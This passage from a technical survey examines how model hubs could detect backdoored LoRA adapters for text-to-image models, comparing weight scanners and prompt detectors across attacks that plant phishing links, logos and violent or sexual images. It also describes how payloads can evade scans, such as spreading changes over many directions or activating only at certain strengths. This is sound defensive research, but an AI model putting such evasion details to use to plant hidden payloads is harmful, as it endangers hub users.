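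PoisonLoRA doesn't change the text encoder, so the text-encoder half of the test would show a drop of exactly zero for every pair. The denoiser half might still detect something, but the experiment covered only MasqLoRA.

False alarms are also likely. The Dissolve LoRA described in MonAI's manual is supposed to make "car" and "dissolve car" produce very different pictures. If its maker trained the text encoder, the similarity between those phrases could fall sharply even though the file is clean. A hub would have to run the test on many clean LoRAs to learn how large a drop is normal.

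### Reading the input directions of a LoRA

A LoRA's weights indicate which words to try. SCOPE, Qiu and colleagues' October 2026 method for finding a LoRA's undisclosed subject, uses the weights to choose its shortlist of prompts.

SCOPE starts from the singular value decomposition that Africa and colleagues used to classify LoRAs by subject. They read the output directions u, while SCOPE reads the input directions v, which describe what the LoRA responds to. Multiplying the decomposition by a token's vector z gives

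ΔW z = σ₁(v₁·z)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·z)u₂ + …

The u vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the response is

‖ΔW z‖² = σ₁²(v₁·z)² + σ₂²(v₂·z)² + …

For input vectors of the same length, the adapter changes the layer's output most when the vector lies along v₁, and not at all when it is at right angles to every v. Qiu and colleagues assume that the strongest directions encode the main subject because every training example reinforces it.

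SCOPE simplifies this formula when it scores a word. It scales z to length 1, takes the squares of its projections on the two strongest directions, and multiplies them:

score = (v₁·z)² × (v₂·z)²

The score does not depend on the singular values, and a word scores high only if it aligns with both directions. SCOPE computes this score for the text encoder and for the cross-attention keys and values in the U-Net's down path (which shrinks the image grid) and up path (which enlarges it). It leaves out the queries because they depend on the image.

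### Searching first, rendering afterwards

The first stage of SCOPE assembles prompts from whole words in the text encoder's vocabulary, words pieced together from two or three fragments, and 3,000 common two-word phrases from a public collection of prompts. The fragments matter because the text encoder often splits up names. SCOPE keeps the 30 best words and 20 best phrases for each of the three parts of the model.

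A full prompt contains three blocks from each part. SCOPE scores the blocks again inside the complete prompt, since the text encoder gives a word a different vector depending on the words around it. An evolutionary search then improves a population of 48 prompts over 100 generations. SCOPE repeats the search three times, and neither the scoring nor the search requires generating images.

The second stage generates ten images for each prompt on a shortlist, five from the base model and five with the LoRA loaded, using the same starting noise for both. It then chooses the best candidate using the tests of sameness, difference and agreement between prompts. With the published settings, the shortlist has at most about 48 prompts, or about 480 images. The image-based search by Chen and colleagues needed up to 80,000 images.

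Qiu and colleagues report no running time and list measuring it among the work that remains before deployment. The image count suggests that the second stage takes minutes on a Stable Diffusion 1.5 LoRA, but the text-only search takes additional time.

### How well SCOPE finds an undisclosed subject

The benchmark contains 164 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Qiu and colleagues collected 48 from public hubs and trained 116 themselves. The subjects are real people, invented people, anime characters and artistic styles.

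SCOPE's average distance from the true subject was 0.114, compared with 0.383 for VisDiff. Experiments with altered versions show that most of this advantage comes from the LoRA's strongest input directions.

| What guided the search | Average distance |
| --- | --- |
| Two strongest directions (SCOPE) | 0.114 |
| Strongest direction only | 0.128 |
| Four strongest directions | 0.127 |
| Two random directions | 0.334 |
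| Two weakest directions | 0.398 |
| No search by alignment | 0.393 |

Varying the number of directions from one to four made little difference, but replacing the strong directions with random ones nearly tripled the distance. Searching without alignment performed slightly worse than VisDiff, which didn't use the weights.

SCOPE often returns odd prompts. For a LoRA of the video-game character Chun-Li, the best prompt included the invented word "chunligirl" along with unrelated words. That prompt is good enough for a moderator, who needs to see the character, not the exact trigger. On SDXL, SCOPE averaged 0.111 for real people, 0.212 for invented people and 0.173 for anime characters. Styles were harder on both models, averaging 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL, not far below the 0.3 limit for a match.

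Another test is closer to the problem of backdoors. Qiu and colleagues trained pairs of LoRAs on the same pictures of a person, using the person's name as the trigger in one and a meaningless string of letters and digits in the other. The average distance rose from 0.129 with names to 0.252 with strings. For invented people on SDXL it reached 0.358, which doesn't count as a match. SCOPE builds its candidates from English words and letter-only fragments, so it could hardly reproduce such strings. It still found most of the subjects because other words lead to them.

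The other test assumed an uploader who knew that SCOPE examines the strongest directions and trained LoRAs to spread their changes over many directions. This cut the measure of concentration by about 90%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 29 LoRAs, in which 25 could still draw their subject on request and SCOPE missed the subject in only one of those 25. This is encouraging, although the test covered just one version of the countermeasure and assumed the uploader didn't know how many directions SCOPE examined.

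Qiu and colleagues tested only LoRAs with a single main subject to hide, and none had backdoors. They caution that an adapter with several equally strong concepts may need repeated or broader searches.

### A payload in a weaker direction

A small example shows why a backdoor could escape a search for the dominant subject. Suppose that a layer has two directions, with singular values 3 and 1. The advertised word's vector lies along v₁, the hidden trigger's lies along v₂, and both have length 1. The squared responses are

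advertised word: 3² × 1² = 9

hidden trigger: 1² × 1² = 1

A search for the largest response returns the advertised word. Words related to it also interfere, because any unit vector whose cosine with v₁ is above one third gets a response greater than 9 × (1/3)² = 1 and outranks the trigger.

SCOPE's own score leaves out the singular values, so a payload in the second direction is at no disadvantage in the first stage. If the advertised word has squared projections of 0.6 and 0.1 on the two directions, and the trigger has 0.1 and 0.6, both score 0.06. A payload in the third direction or lower adds nothing to the score, though, and a rank-16 LoRA has up to 16 directions in each layer. The second stage, which rewards agreement between prompts, would still favour the advertised subject.

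This is an inference from the formulas, not a result. It also suggests a remedy that Qiu and colleagues don't try. The page of a backdoored LoRA normally lists the advertised word, so a scanner could subtract from each candidate vector its component along the advertised word's vector, then rank the candidates by how strongly the LoRA responds to what is left. In the example, the advertised word would score zero and the trigger would rank first.

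The example assumes that the backdoor leaves a weaker signal than the advertised subject, which may be wrong. Making one word produce entirely different content can require a larger change than teaching a style does. The best evidence on this comes from a scanner that ranks words by their whole response.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

TokenScanner, the tool that Liu and Zhang built on their analysis of repeated words, tries every entry in the text encoder's vocabulary. It puts each one into four fixed sentences, such as "a photo of" followed by the word. For the denoiser, it multiplies the size of the LoRA's change to the key by the size of its change to the value:

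‖ΔW_K z‖ × ‖ΔW_V z‖

It takes the median of this product across the cross-attention layers and the four sentences. For the text encoder, it measures how far the LoRA moves the word's vector.

The result is a ranked list of words, which TokenScanner also uses to decide whether to flag the file. For the denoiser, it divides the total score of the top five words by the total for the top 20. This ratio is 0.25 if all 20 score the same and approaches 1 if a few words score far higher than the rest. For the text encoder, it uses the largest single movement. It flags the file if it scores higher than about 90% of a reference set of clean LoRAs that modify the same parts of the model.

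Liu and Zhang tested this on 840 backdoored LoRAs and 840 popular clean ones from public hubs. The backdoored files came from seven settings of four attacks, with 120 files per setting. One of the attacks, Rickrolling, changes only the text encoder and uses look-alike characters as triggers.

| Attack | Part changed | Files flagged | Trigger ranked first | Trigger in top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
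| MasqLoRA, object | Both | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, style | Both | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common word | Denoiser | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret key | Denoiser | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling, both versions | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall, TokenScanner flagged 96.6% of the backdoored files and 11.0% of the clean ones. The trigger, or part of it, ranked in the top five for 99.4% of the backdoored files.

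In most of these LoRAs, the hidden trigger outranked every other word, including the advertised one. The two-direction example therefore gets the order wrong for the attacks tested here, at least when the score counts all the directions. The secret-key results are especially useful because password-like keys were the easiest case for a scanner that reads weights, and the image-based search was least likely to find them.

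A threshold at the 90th percentile of clean files will, by design, flag about a tenth of clean files. Moving it to the 95th percentile cut false alarms to 5.2% but reduced detection to 84.3%. At the default setting, a hub with 875 uploads a day would get about 96 false alarms daily, compared with 280 at the false alarm rate of PEFTGuard's best result on image LoRAs.

The size of the reference set also limits how strict the threshold can be. The set contains 200 clean LoRAs of three types, including 60 that change only the text encoder. With 60 files, the percentile moves in steps of 1.7 points, so a hub would need at least 1,000 clean references of each type to set a false positive rate of 0.1%.

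For every setting except the secret-key one, Liu and Zhang trained 120 clean LoRAs with the same configuration as the backdoored files. TokenScanner flagged none of them, so it is not just recognising an attack's rank or training recipe. They also rejected a simpler score, the largest response in the denoiser. It caught every VillanDiffusion file, but partly because those LoRAs had large training sets, which made all their responses larger.

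Results beyond Stable Diffusion 1.5 are limited. Liu and Zhang tested two secret keys and two look-alike characters on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two newer models with transformer denoisers. Detection was 100% at a 10% false positive rate in all cases but one. In that case, a password-like key raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring words, so the top five no longer stood out from the top 20. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored detection, but a hub scanning an unknown file wouldn't know which group size to use.

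### From ranked words to a few hundred images

The ranking may be more useful to a hub than the verdict. For VillanDiffusion, the verdict missed a fifth of the files, but the trigger ranked among the top five words for 98.3% of them. A hub could skip the verdict and generate images for each upload's top five words.

With ten images per word from the LoRA and ten from the base model, each with and without the advertised word, this would take

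5 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 200 images

per file. For 875 uploads a day, that is 175,000 images, or between two and three GPUs at the speed of the search by Chen and colleagues. Their search on every upload would need about 875. Rendering only for files that TokenScanner flags would take about a quarter of one GPU's day, at the price of missing more backdoors.

The text-only scan adds almost nothing to this. It took about 0.4 seconds for a LoRA that changes only the denoiser and 3.4 seconds with the text encoder included, not counting the time to load the model and prepare stored values. At the slower speed, scanning a day's uploads would take about 50 minutes.

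Liu and Zhang did not run this combined process end to end, so its false positive rate is unknown. The top five words for a clean LoRA will often include its intended trigger, which the hub can exclude if the LoRA's page lists it. A person or a model still has to judge the images generated from the remaining words.

The scan also scores each vocabulary entry separately, so a trigger that works only when several ordinary words appear together might not give any single word a high score. The tests don't show whether this happens, because finding any one piece of a longer trigger counted as a success.

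### Checking for a payload known in advance

Sometimes a hub is looking for a specific subject, such as a brand's logo or a celebrity. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents PAIA, a tool that checks whether a LoRA has learned a subject shown in a handful of example pictures.

PAIA adds noise to each picture and has the denoiser estimate that noise, once with the LoRA and once without. A LoRA that has learned the subject should make a smaller error on its pictures than the base model does:

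difference = ‖ε_LoRA − ε‖² − ‖ε_base − ε‖²

Here ε is the noise that PAIA added, and the other two terms are the estimates. An outlier detector trained on pictures of unrelated subjects determines whether the difference is unusual. PAIA runs the denoiser but doesn't generate an image or need the trigger word. In the noisier half of the process, where the prompt has the most influence, PAIA replaces the LoRA's cross-attention weights with the base model's.

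PAIA's accuracy on 690 LoRAs from Civitai was between 92.7% and 96.9%, depending on the category, and changed little when one LoRA contained up to three subjects. Yuan and colleagues also trained 60 LoRAs with trigger words unrelated to the subject, as a simple imitation of a backdoor, and PAIA found the subject in all of them. Qiu and colleagues rebuilt PAIA from its description for their own comparison. Their version recognised every true subject but also accepted some wrong ones, for an accuracy of 95.1%. In the same comparison, SCOPE scored 98.0%, although it had to discover the subject first.

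These results probably don't carry over to a well-made backdoor. The imitation backdoors changed the word that calls up a LoRA's subject, but the LoRAs had no separate advertised function to mask the change. PAIA generates its prompts by captioning the example pictures, so a payload that responds only to a secret key would stay dormant. PAIA is even less suited to detecting PoisonLoRA's secret-key version, which changes the cross-attention weights that PAIA switches off for half of the process. Yuan and colleagues leave deliberate evasion by uploaders to future work.

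Checking a long list of payloads also takes a lot of compute. PAIA took about 483 seconds for the first subject it checked in a LoRA and 54 seconds for each later one. Checking 875 daily uploads for 100 logos each would require about 59 GPUs running continuously on the same hardware.

### Clean fine-tuning also changes unrelated words

Several of these methods treat a change in how the model handles an unrelated word as a warning sign, but *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It compares a base model with a fine-tuned version and searches for the words whose cross-attention maps, the weights that link each word to each part of the picture, differ most between the two.

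After ordinary fine-tuning on pictures of a dog, the most affected words in Stable Diffusion 3.5 included "bible", "dragon" and "devil". In Stable Diffusion 2.1 they included "woman" and "car" as well as "dog". The fine-tuning had affected concepts other than the dog, even though no one had planted a backdoor.

The ranking is noisy, however. Laria and colleagues checked it by generating images for the words ranked most and least affected and measuring how similar the two models' images were. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 the average similarity was 0.81 for both groups, and on 1.5 it was 0.81 for the most affected words and 0.85 for the least. DriftScope is also slow because it runs hundreds of searches through the first few denoising steps of both models. Laria and colleagues didn't test it on backdoors.

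This kind of spillover may account for some of the clean public LoRAs that TokenScanner flags. It is also a problem for semantic probing, which assumes that clean LoRAs shift word similarities only slightly. If a dog LoRA can change how a model draws "bible", a scanner needs to generate images from the word before treating the change as a backdoor.

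## Detecting triggered prompts during image generation

Backdoors can be caught during image generation as well as at upload, because whoever runs the generator can examine each prompt as it arrives. Several research groups have built detectors that do this. They designed them for a company that deploys a complete image model from an untrusted source, so most of their test attacks alter the base model or its text encoder. However, VillanDiffusion, an attack included in all of their tests, puts the backdoor in a LoRA.

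How well these detectors work depends on how much of the picture the trigger controls. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes universal backdoors from class-specific ones. A universal backdoor's trigger produces nearly the same picture whatever else the prompt describes, while a class-specific backdoor's trigger changes one kind of object and leaves the rest of the scene alone. VillanDiffusion is universal, and MasqLoRA's "cool car" is closer to class-specific.

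### Attention maps that look alike

In *T2IShield* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented what they believe was the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image models. It uses the cross-attention maps that link each token to parts of the picture. In an ordinary picture of a man near a beach, the map for "man" highlights the man and the map for "beach" highlights the beach. A universal trigger suppresses the other words, and all the maps take on much the same shape.

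T2IShield has two tests for this. The simpler one averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps and computes

F = (‖M₁ − M̄‖ + … + ‖M_L − M̄‖) / L

Here M₁ to M_L are the maps of the L tokens, M̄ is their average, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a difference. A low F means the maps are alike, and the test flags any prompt with F below 2.5. The other test describes the variation between maps in more detail, using a covariance matrix, and passes the matrix to a linear classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

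Wang and colleagues tried both tests on triggers and payloads absent from the training prompts. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that are flagged). On Rickrolling, which changes the text encoder, the simple test scored 95.0% and the covariance test 90.8%. On VillanDiffusion, planted in a rank-4 LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the simple test scored 78.0% and the covariance test 86.9%.

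Those VillanDiffusion scores hide many false alarms. The simple test caught 95.8% of the triggered prompts, but its precision was only 66.1%. If the evaluation used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the simple test wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones, and the covariance test flagged nearly a quarter.

T2IShield can also locate the trigger word. It splits a flagged prompt in half, generates an image from each half, keeps the half whose image still resembles the full prompt's image, and repeats until one token remains. If neither half's image resembles it, T2IShield treats the flag as a false alarm. The search located triggers with an F1 score of 86.4%. Wang and colleagues consider it too slow to run on every prompt, but a hub could run it on only the flagged ones.

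The same researchers later turned to how the maps change as the picture forms. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the signal comes from the marker that ends every prompt, whose vector summarises the whole text. With a clean prompt, attention to this marker changes quickly in the early steps. With a triggered prompt it changes more slowly, relative to the other tokens. The detector adds up the difference over a few steps:

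score = sum of (change in the end marker's map − average change in the other maps)

Most clean prompts scored above zero and most triggered prompts below it. A more elaborate version also models how the maps influence one another.

The detector uses only the first five or six denoising steps, so it took 0.32 seconds per prompt, or 0.41 in the elaborate version, compared with about 3.2 seconds for T2IShield. On VillanDiffusion, again in a rank-4 LoRA, the two versions had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. Their average AUCs over five attacks were 0.862 and 0.877, and both were close to 0.6 on one of the five, BadT2I. Tests with Rickrolling suggest that the detector works better on long prompts, since both versions were almost perfect on prompts of more than 60 tokens.

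### Changing the prompt and watching the result

A detector can also vary the prompt and measure how much the output changes. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this without access to the model's weights. It makes several copies of the prompt and adds an unrelated phrase to each, such as "Iron Man". A clean prompt then gives a different picture each time, while a universal trigger keeps producing its payload. UFID converts the pictures into vectors with an image encoder such as CLIP, combines the similarities between all pairs into one score, and flags the prompt if the score is too high.

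On VillanDiffusion, UFID had an AUC of 0.96 with one set of training data and 0.94 with another. Its AUC was lower, at 0.82 and 0.81, on a backdoor planted with personalization methods, which teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID has trouble when the payload images are as varied as clean ones. UFID also has to generate several complete images for each prompt it checks.

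NaviT2I removes words instead of adding them. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), replace each content word in turn with blank padding, run a single denoising step, and measure how much the activity throughout the denoiser changes. For each word k they calculate

V_k = change in the denoiser's activity / change in the prompt's text vectors

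The division keeps a word from standing out just because it carries much of the prompt's meaning. The prompt's score is the largest V divided by the average of the values below the 75th percentile. Suppose six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The four values below the 75th percentile average 1.0, so the score is 3, and the sixth word is the likely trigger.

One step is enough because the prompt has most of its influence at the start. Zhai and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised assumptions. When they switched prompts partway through a 50-step run, the finished image matched the earlier prompt, even when the later one was used for more of the steps.

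The threshold is the mean score of a sample of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations, so setting it requires no examples of any backdoor. If clean scores were normally distributed, this threshold would flag between 11% and 12% of clean prompts, which is a high rate for a service with many users.

The captions in the main tests had about six content words each, so NaviT2I needed about seven denoising steps per prompt. This took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID on the same hardware. Longer prompts need more steps. A list of 29 tags would need 30, as many as Chen and colleagues used to render a whole image.

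### Comparing a word with the object it describes

Xu and colleagues' detector, GrainPS, pairs each object word in a prompt with every other word. It then compares the cross-attention keys and values of each pair, such as "beautiful cat", with those of the object word alone, averaged over all the cross-attention layers. An ordinary adjective changes the keys and values little, but a trigger that turns cats into zebras changes them a lot.

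Some innocent pairs also differ a lot, such as "motorcycle store" and "store". GrainPS corrects for this with BERT, a separate language model that has no backdoor:

score = similarity in the image model − similarity in BERT

A score below −0.29 adds one point against the added word, or two if the two words are neighbours. If a word's total is high enough, GrainPS flags the prompt and identifies that word as the trigger. The cut-off comes from 1,000 clean captions, so GrainPS doesn't need examples of backdoors either.

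Xu and colleagues trained six backdoored models for each of four attacks and tested every model on 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. The detector's F1 score was 93.1% on VillanDiffusion, 88.4% on the personalization attack and 86.9% on EvilEdit. Based on the precision and recall, it flagged roughly 6%, 9% and 17% of clean prompts, respectively.

GrainPS took 11.8 seconds per prompt, although its signal requires no denoising. Xu and colleagues don't break this time down.

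### Payloads that change only part of the picture

Zhai and colleagues compared three of the detectors on the same backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the detectors' AUCs, with a range where the researchers tested two triggers. For the personalization attack and EvilEdit, they kept only prompts on which the backdoor worked.

| Detector | VillanDiffusion: whole picture, in a LoRA | Personalization: one object | EvilEdit: one object | BadT2I: part of the picture |
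| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 0.926–0.980 | 0.685 | 0.578 | 0.621–0.707 |
| UFID | 0.957–0.999 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.476–0.624 |
| NaviT2I | 0.989–0.999 | 0.998 | 0.855 | 0.897–0.970 |

All three detect triggers that control the whole image. T2IShield and UFID do little better than guessing on several triggers with narrower effects, where the rest of the prompt still shapes the scene and the maps and images still vary. Xu and colleagues found the same split, with F1 scores of 20.4% for T2IShield and 11.1% for UFID on the personalization attack. Some newer attacks largely evade these older detectors by deliberately avoiding the uniform maps and images they rely on.

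The published numbers also vary between laboratories. UFID's AUC on the personalization attack was above 0.8 in its own paper and 0.64 in the comparison by Zhai and colleagues. Each team trained its own backdoors and chose its own prompts and settings. *BackdoorDM* (2025) attempts to provide a common benchmark. It sorts attacks on diffusion models into three types and their payloads into five, and uses GPT-4o to evaluate them all in the same way. New detectors keep appearing, including *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), which looks for irregularities in a model's noise estimates over time.

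### What the tests show about LoRAs

VillanDiffusion is the only backdoored LoRA in the tests of these five detectors. The personalization attack is similar because its methods include Textual Inversion embeddings, but it doesn't require a LoRA. The VillanDiffusion results are good, with AUCs above 0.98 for the newer detectors, but they are limited evidence of how the detectors would perform on a LoRA from a hub, for two reasons.

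VillanDiffusion is easier to detect because its trigger takes over the whole picture, while the payloads of MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA mostly don't. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran any of these five detectors on their own LoRAs, so the best available estimate comes from results on similar attacks. MasqLoRA swaps one object for another, like the personalization attack. PoisonLoRA's secret-key version rewrites cross-attention weights, like EvilEdit, and its logo version adds a detail to an otherwise normal picture, like BadT2I. On that reasoning, T2IShield and UFID would miss most of these backdoors and NaviT2I would catch many. GrainPS should do well on MasqLoRA, since "cool car" and "car" have very different keys and values, but it might miss a logo that leaves the main object unchanged.

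None of the tests includes a clean LoRA with an advertised trigger word. The clean prompts were mostly ordinary captions, or triggered prompts with the trigger removed. On a hub, "dissolve car" is an ordinary prompt for a user of the Dissolve LoRA. Removing "dissolve" would probably change the denoiser's activity more than removing any other word, so NaviT2I might flag the prompt. GrainPS might flag it because "dissolve car" and "car" differ with the LoRA loaded. UFID might flag a character LoRA that draws the same face whatever phrase follows the trigger.

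A hub could reduce these errors, because it knows which LoRAs are loaded and which words their pages advertise. NaviT2I could ignore the advertised words when it looks for an outlier. A detector that uses a threshold could have a separate threshold for each LoRA, set using prompts that contain the advertised word. Nobody seems to have tried either approach.

### Checking live prompts on a hub's generator

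Running a prompt detector on the hub's own generator has a large advantage because the hub doesn't have to guess the trigger. The user supplies it, along with the base model, LoRA strengths and any other LoRAs. This matters most when the trigger is a secret key. The detector also doesn't need to know the payload, so it could flag logos and web addresses that the hub's image classifiers would probably pass.

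Some detectors add little computation. T2IShield's tests use cross-attention maps that the generator already computes, so they would add only about a hundredth of a second, but they give a result only after the last denoising step. Dynamic attention analysis could stop the generation of a suspicious image after six steps. UFID would multiply the computation for every image several times over.

Triggered prompts are harder to detect on the hub's newer models. According to Zhai and colleagues, T2IShield can't run on models with transformer denoisers, such as FLUX, because it needs a U-Net's attention maps. They tested NaviT2I on one such model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, with two Rickrolling backdoors in the text encoder. NaviT2I's AUC was 0.999 for a trigger that replaced the whole picture and 0.828 for one that changed its style. UFID was close to chance on both. There is no comparable test with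 a backdoored LoRA for a transformer model.

False alarms would make it impractical to block every flagged prompt. At Civitai's 2024 rate of about 1.6 million images and videos a day, each with its own prompt, a detector that flagged 6% of clean prompts would raise nearly 100,000 false alarms a day. A hub could instead collect the alarms for each LoRA. NaviT2I and GrainPS both point to a particular word. If one ordinary word kept standing out in prompts that used a certain LoRA but rarely did otherwise, it would be a good candidate for a hidden trigger, and the hub could render a few images to check it. This would work better for triggers that many people type than for secret keys.

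A defense can also alter prompts without checking them for triggers. *PEPPER* (2025) aims to remove the trigger by rewriting each prompt into a longer one with different wording that should give a similar picture. With LoRAs, the rewriting could also remove the advertised word that the user needs, so a hub would have to keep the advertised words and rewrite the rest.

### Can a prompt detector scan a file?

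The researchers who built the LoRA attacks doubt that these detectors are of much use, but they give different reasons, some stronger than others.

Lyu and colleagues call prompt-level defences such as T2IShield and GrainPS infeasible for auditing LoRAs because the auditor would have to test prompts exhaustively. This holds for T2IShield, which takes 3.2 seconds per prompt and would need about 44 hours per LoRA to try each of the 49,408 entries in Stable Diffusion 1.5's vocabulary once. The faster version of dynamic attention analysis would need more than four hours per LoRA, so checking 875 uploads a day would occupy about 160 GPUs. Searching for triggers of several words would multiply the work further. TokenScanner ranks the whole vocabulary in a few seconds.

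The objection is weaker for GrainPS, since a scanner can compute keys and values without running the denoiser. The semantic probing that Lyu and colleagues propose as an alternative measures nearly the same thing. The main difference is that semantic probing uses the clean base model as its baseline, while GrainPS uses BERT. For a LoRA, the base model is probably the better choice, because the hub already has it and it shares the LoRA's text encoder and layers. A hub could therefore adapt GrainPS into a file scanner by pairing the LoRA's subject with a long list of words, though choosing that list would still be a problem.

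Wang and colleagues built and tested T2IShield on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which works on a compressed grid and takes text prompts. Half of their test attacks were VillanDiffusion backdoors in LoRAs. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong to set T2IShield aside as applicable only to "pixel-level diffusion", meaning models that work directly on pixels. That description suits some of the other defences on their list better. TERD, for instance, works only for models that take no prompt, according to Guan and colleagues.

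They dismiss dynamic attention analysis and GrainPS for a different reason, which is that both require unrealistic knowledge of the attacker. This is partly fair to dynamic attention analysis, whose thresholds come from labelled triggered prompts. For each attack, the researchers used four backdoors to set the thresholds and two to test them. But its signal carried over to attacks outside the training set. When the elaborate version was trained on VillanDiffusion alone, its average AUC over all five attacks was 0.90. The criticism looks wrong for GrainPS, which needs only the model's weights and some clean captions, and a hub has both. If the objection is that someone has to supply a prompt containing the trigger, it applies to every detector here, but it only rules out using them to scan uploaded files, not to check live prompts.

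Both papers therefore left out a fairly easy experiment, which would be to load MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA files, run NaviT2I and GrainPS on prompts with and without the hidden trigger, and repeat this with clean LoRAs and their advertised trigger words. The test on clean LoRAs would matter most because it would measure the false alarms a hub should expect.

If those results were good, a prompt detector could also help check uploads once another method had narrowed the list of possible trigger words. Running NaviT2I on TokenScanner's top five words, each placed in four short sentences, would take about 25 seconds per LoRA, or about six hours a day on one GPU for 875 uploads. Rendering images of those words for every upload would take two or three GPUs running all day. A high score wouldn't show what a word makes the model draw, so the hub would still have to render images for the words that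 stood out.

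## Why a scan of one file in one setting is incomplete

When a hub scans a LoRA at upload, users have not yet chosen a strength, base model, prompt or extra LoRAs, so the hub has to pick a configuration itself. If the payload rarely appears in that configuration, test images may not reveal it, even if the hub has guessed the hidden trigger.

### Strength

Chen and colleagues tested their PoisonLoRA backdoors at strengths from 0.5 to 1.5. The rates again appear to come from 50 images per setting. Each range in the table covers five LoRAs.

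| Payload | Success at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.4 | Payload without the hidden trigger, at 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing link | 0% | 0–38% | 98–100% | 80–100% | 14–48% |
| Brand logo | 32–54% | 56–80% | 90–98% | 94–100% | 2–10% |
| Sexual images | 2–24% | 34–84% | 80–98% | 94–100% | 0–10% |
| Bloody images | 8–30% | 56–72% | 94–100% | 36–100% | 0–6% |

Raising the strength from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the success rate from 8% to 98% for one LoRA with the bloody payload, and from 32% to 90% for one with the logo. In two of the five LoRAs, the phishing link appeared in only 4% of triggered images at 0.8, but in 98% or more at 1.0. If a scan rendered ten triggered images from either of those two files at 0.8, there would be about a 66% chance that none contained the link.

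A scan at a LoRA strength of about 0.7, a value many people use, would clear files that reliably produce their payload at 1.0. A strength far above 1.0 can also hide a payload. One LoRA's success rate at producing bloody images fell from 100% at 1.0 to 6% at 1.5, perhaps because the LoRA distorts the whole picture at that strength.

Testing a LoRA at high strength could still help find phishing links. At strength 1.0, the link appeared in about 2% of images generated without the hidden trigger. At 1.4, the rate was between 14% and 48%. Even at 14%, 20 such images would have a 95% chance of including at least one link, so a hub could find this kind of backdoor without guessing the trigger. It would first have to run the same test on clean LoRAs, which may also produce stray lettering at high strength. The test would work poorly for secret keys, which appeared in at most 10% of untriggered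 images at 1.4 and often in none.

A strength of 1.0 changes the model more with some LoRAs than with others, because the stored weight changes differ in size. A sensible scan therefore starts at the strength the LoRA's page recommends, then repeats the test at 1.0 or somewhat higher.

Some weight-based scores avoid the problem. At strength α, the score that TokenScanner gives a word in the denoiser becomes

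‖αΔW_K z‖ × ‖αΔW_V z‖ = α² × ‖ΔW_K z‖ × ‖ΔW_V z‖

Every word's score grows by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The factor also cancels in the ratio that TokenScanner uses to flag files. It doesn't cancel in TokenScanner's text-encoder score, which uses the size of the largest movement directly.

A hub could therefore rank words once and render images only for the top five, at two LoRA strengths. The second strength adds only 100 images to the 200 per file estimated earlier, because the base model's images don't depend on the LoRA's strength. Scanning 875 uploads a day this way would take between three and four GPUs.

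### The words around the trigger

All five phishing LoRAs produced their link more often when the prompt included the advertised trigger word, by between 7 and 87 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the link appeared in 97.8% of images with the word and 10.8% without it. The word made almost no difference to the logo payload, and it lowered the success rate of the bloody payload in all five LoRAs, by between 1 and 70 points.

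If a hub can test only one version of each prompt, it should use the one with the advertised word. Across the 20 configurations that Chen and colleagues tested, the lowest success rate with the word was 28.4%, at which ten images would show the payload at least once about 96% of the time. The lowest rate without the word was 10.8%, at which ten images could easily miss the payload. Testing both versions is safer, and the 200 images allotted to each file are already enough to do so.

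Surrounding words also affect a scanner that never renders an image. When Liu and Zhang had TokenScanner score each vocabulary entry by itself, it flagged 58.6% of backdoored LoRAs. Placing the entry in one short sentence raised the detection rate to 95.0%, and using four sentences raised it to 96.6%. The false positive rate stayed between 8% and 11%.

### Base model and sampler

Changing the base model made much less difference. Chen and colleagues built their LoRAs on DreamShaper and ran two of them on Civitai's generator with three other variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The logo appeared in 94% to 99% of triggered images and the phishing link in 94% to 100%. On Liblib, with four other variants, the range was 83% to 100%. A hub can probably scan on one base model per family and expect the result to hold for the others.

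This conclusion might not apply to every backdoor, because PoisonLoRA's training is designed to make the payload survive a change of base model. A cruder backdoor might work only on the base model its maker used, which is a reason to scan the LoRA on the base model listed on its page.

Accidental activation varied more than success did. On Civitai, the logo appeared without its trigger in 7% of images on DreamShaper and in none on the other three models, with 100 images per setting. The rate also depended on the sampler, the procedure that decides how much noise to remove at each step. On DreamShaper, three samplers gave rates of 8% to 10%, and two others gave 23% and 24%. A moderator who rendered a few ordinary images could easily see the logo with one sampler and miss it with another.

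### Merged and stacked LoRAs

Loading two LoRAs together and merging them into one file use the same arithmetic. In both cases the layer ends up with

W + α(w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights given to the two LoRAs. When someone publishes the merged file, other users see a new LoRA with a new name, a new hash and perhaps a different list of trigger words.

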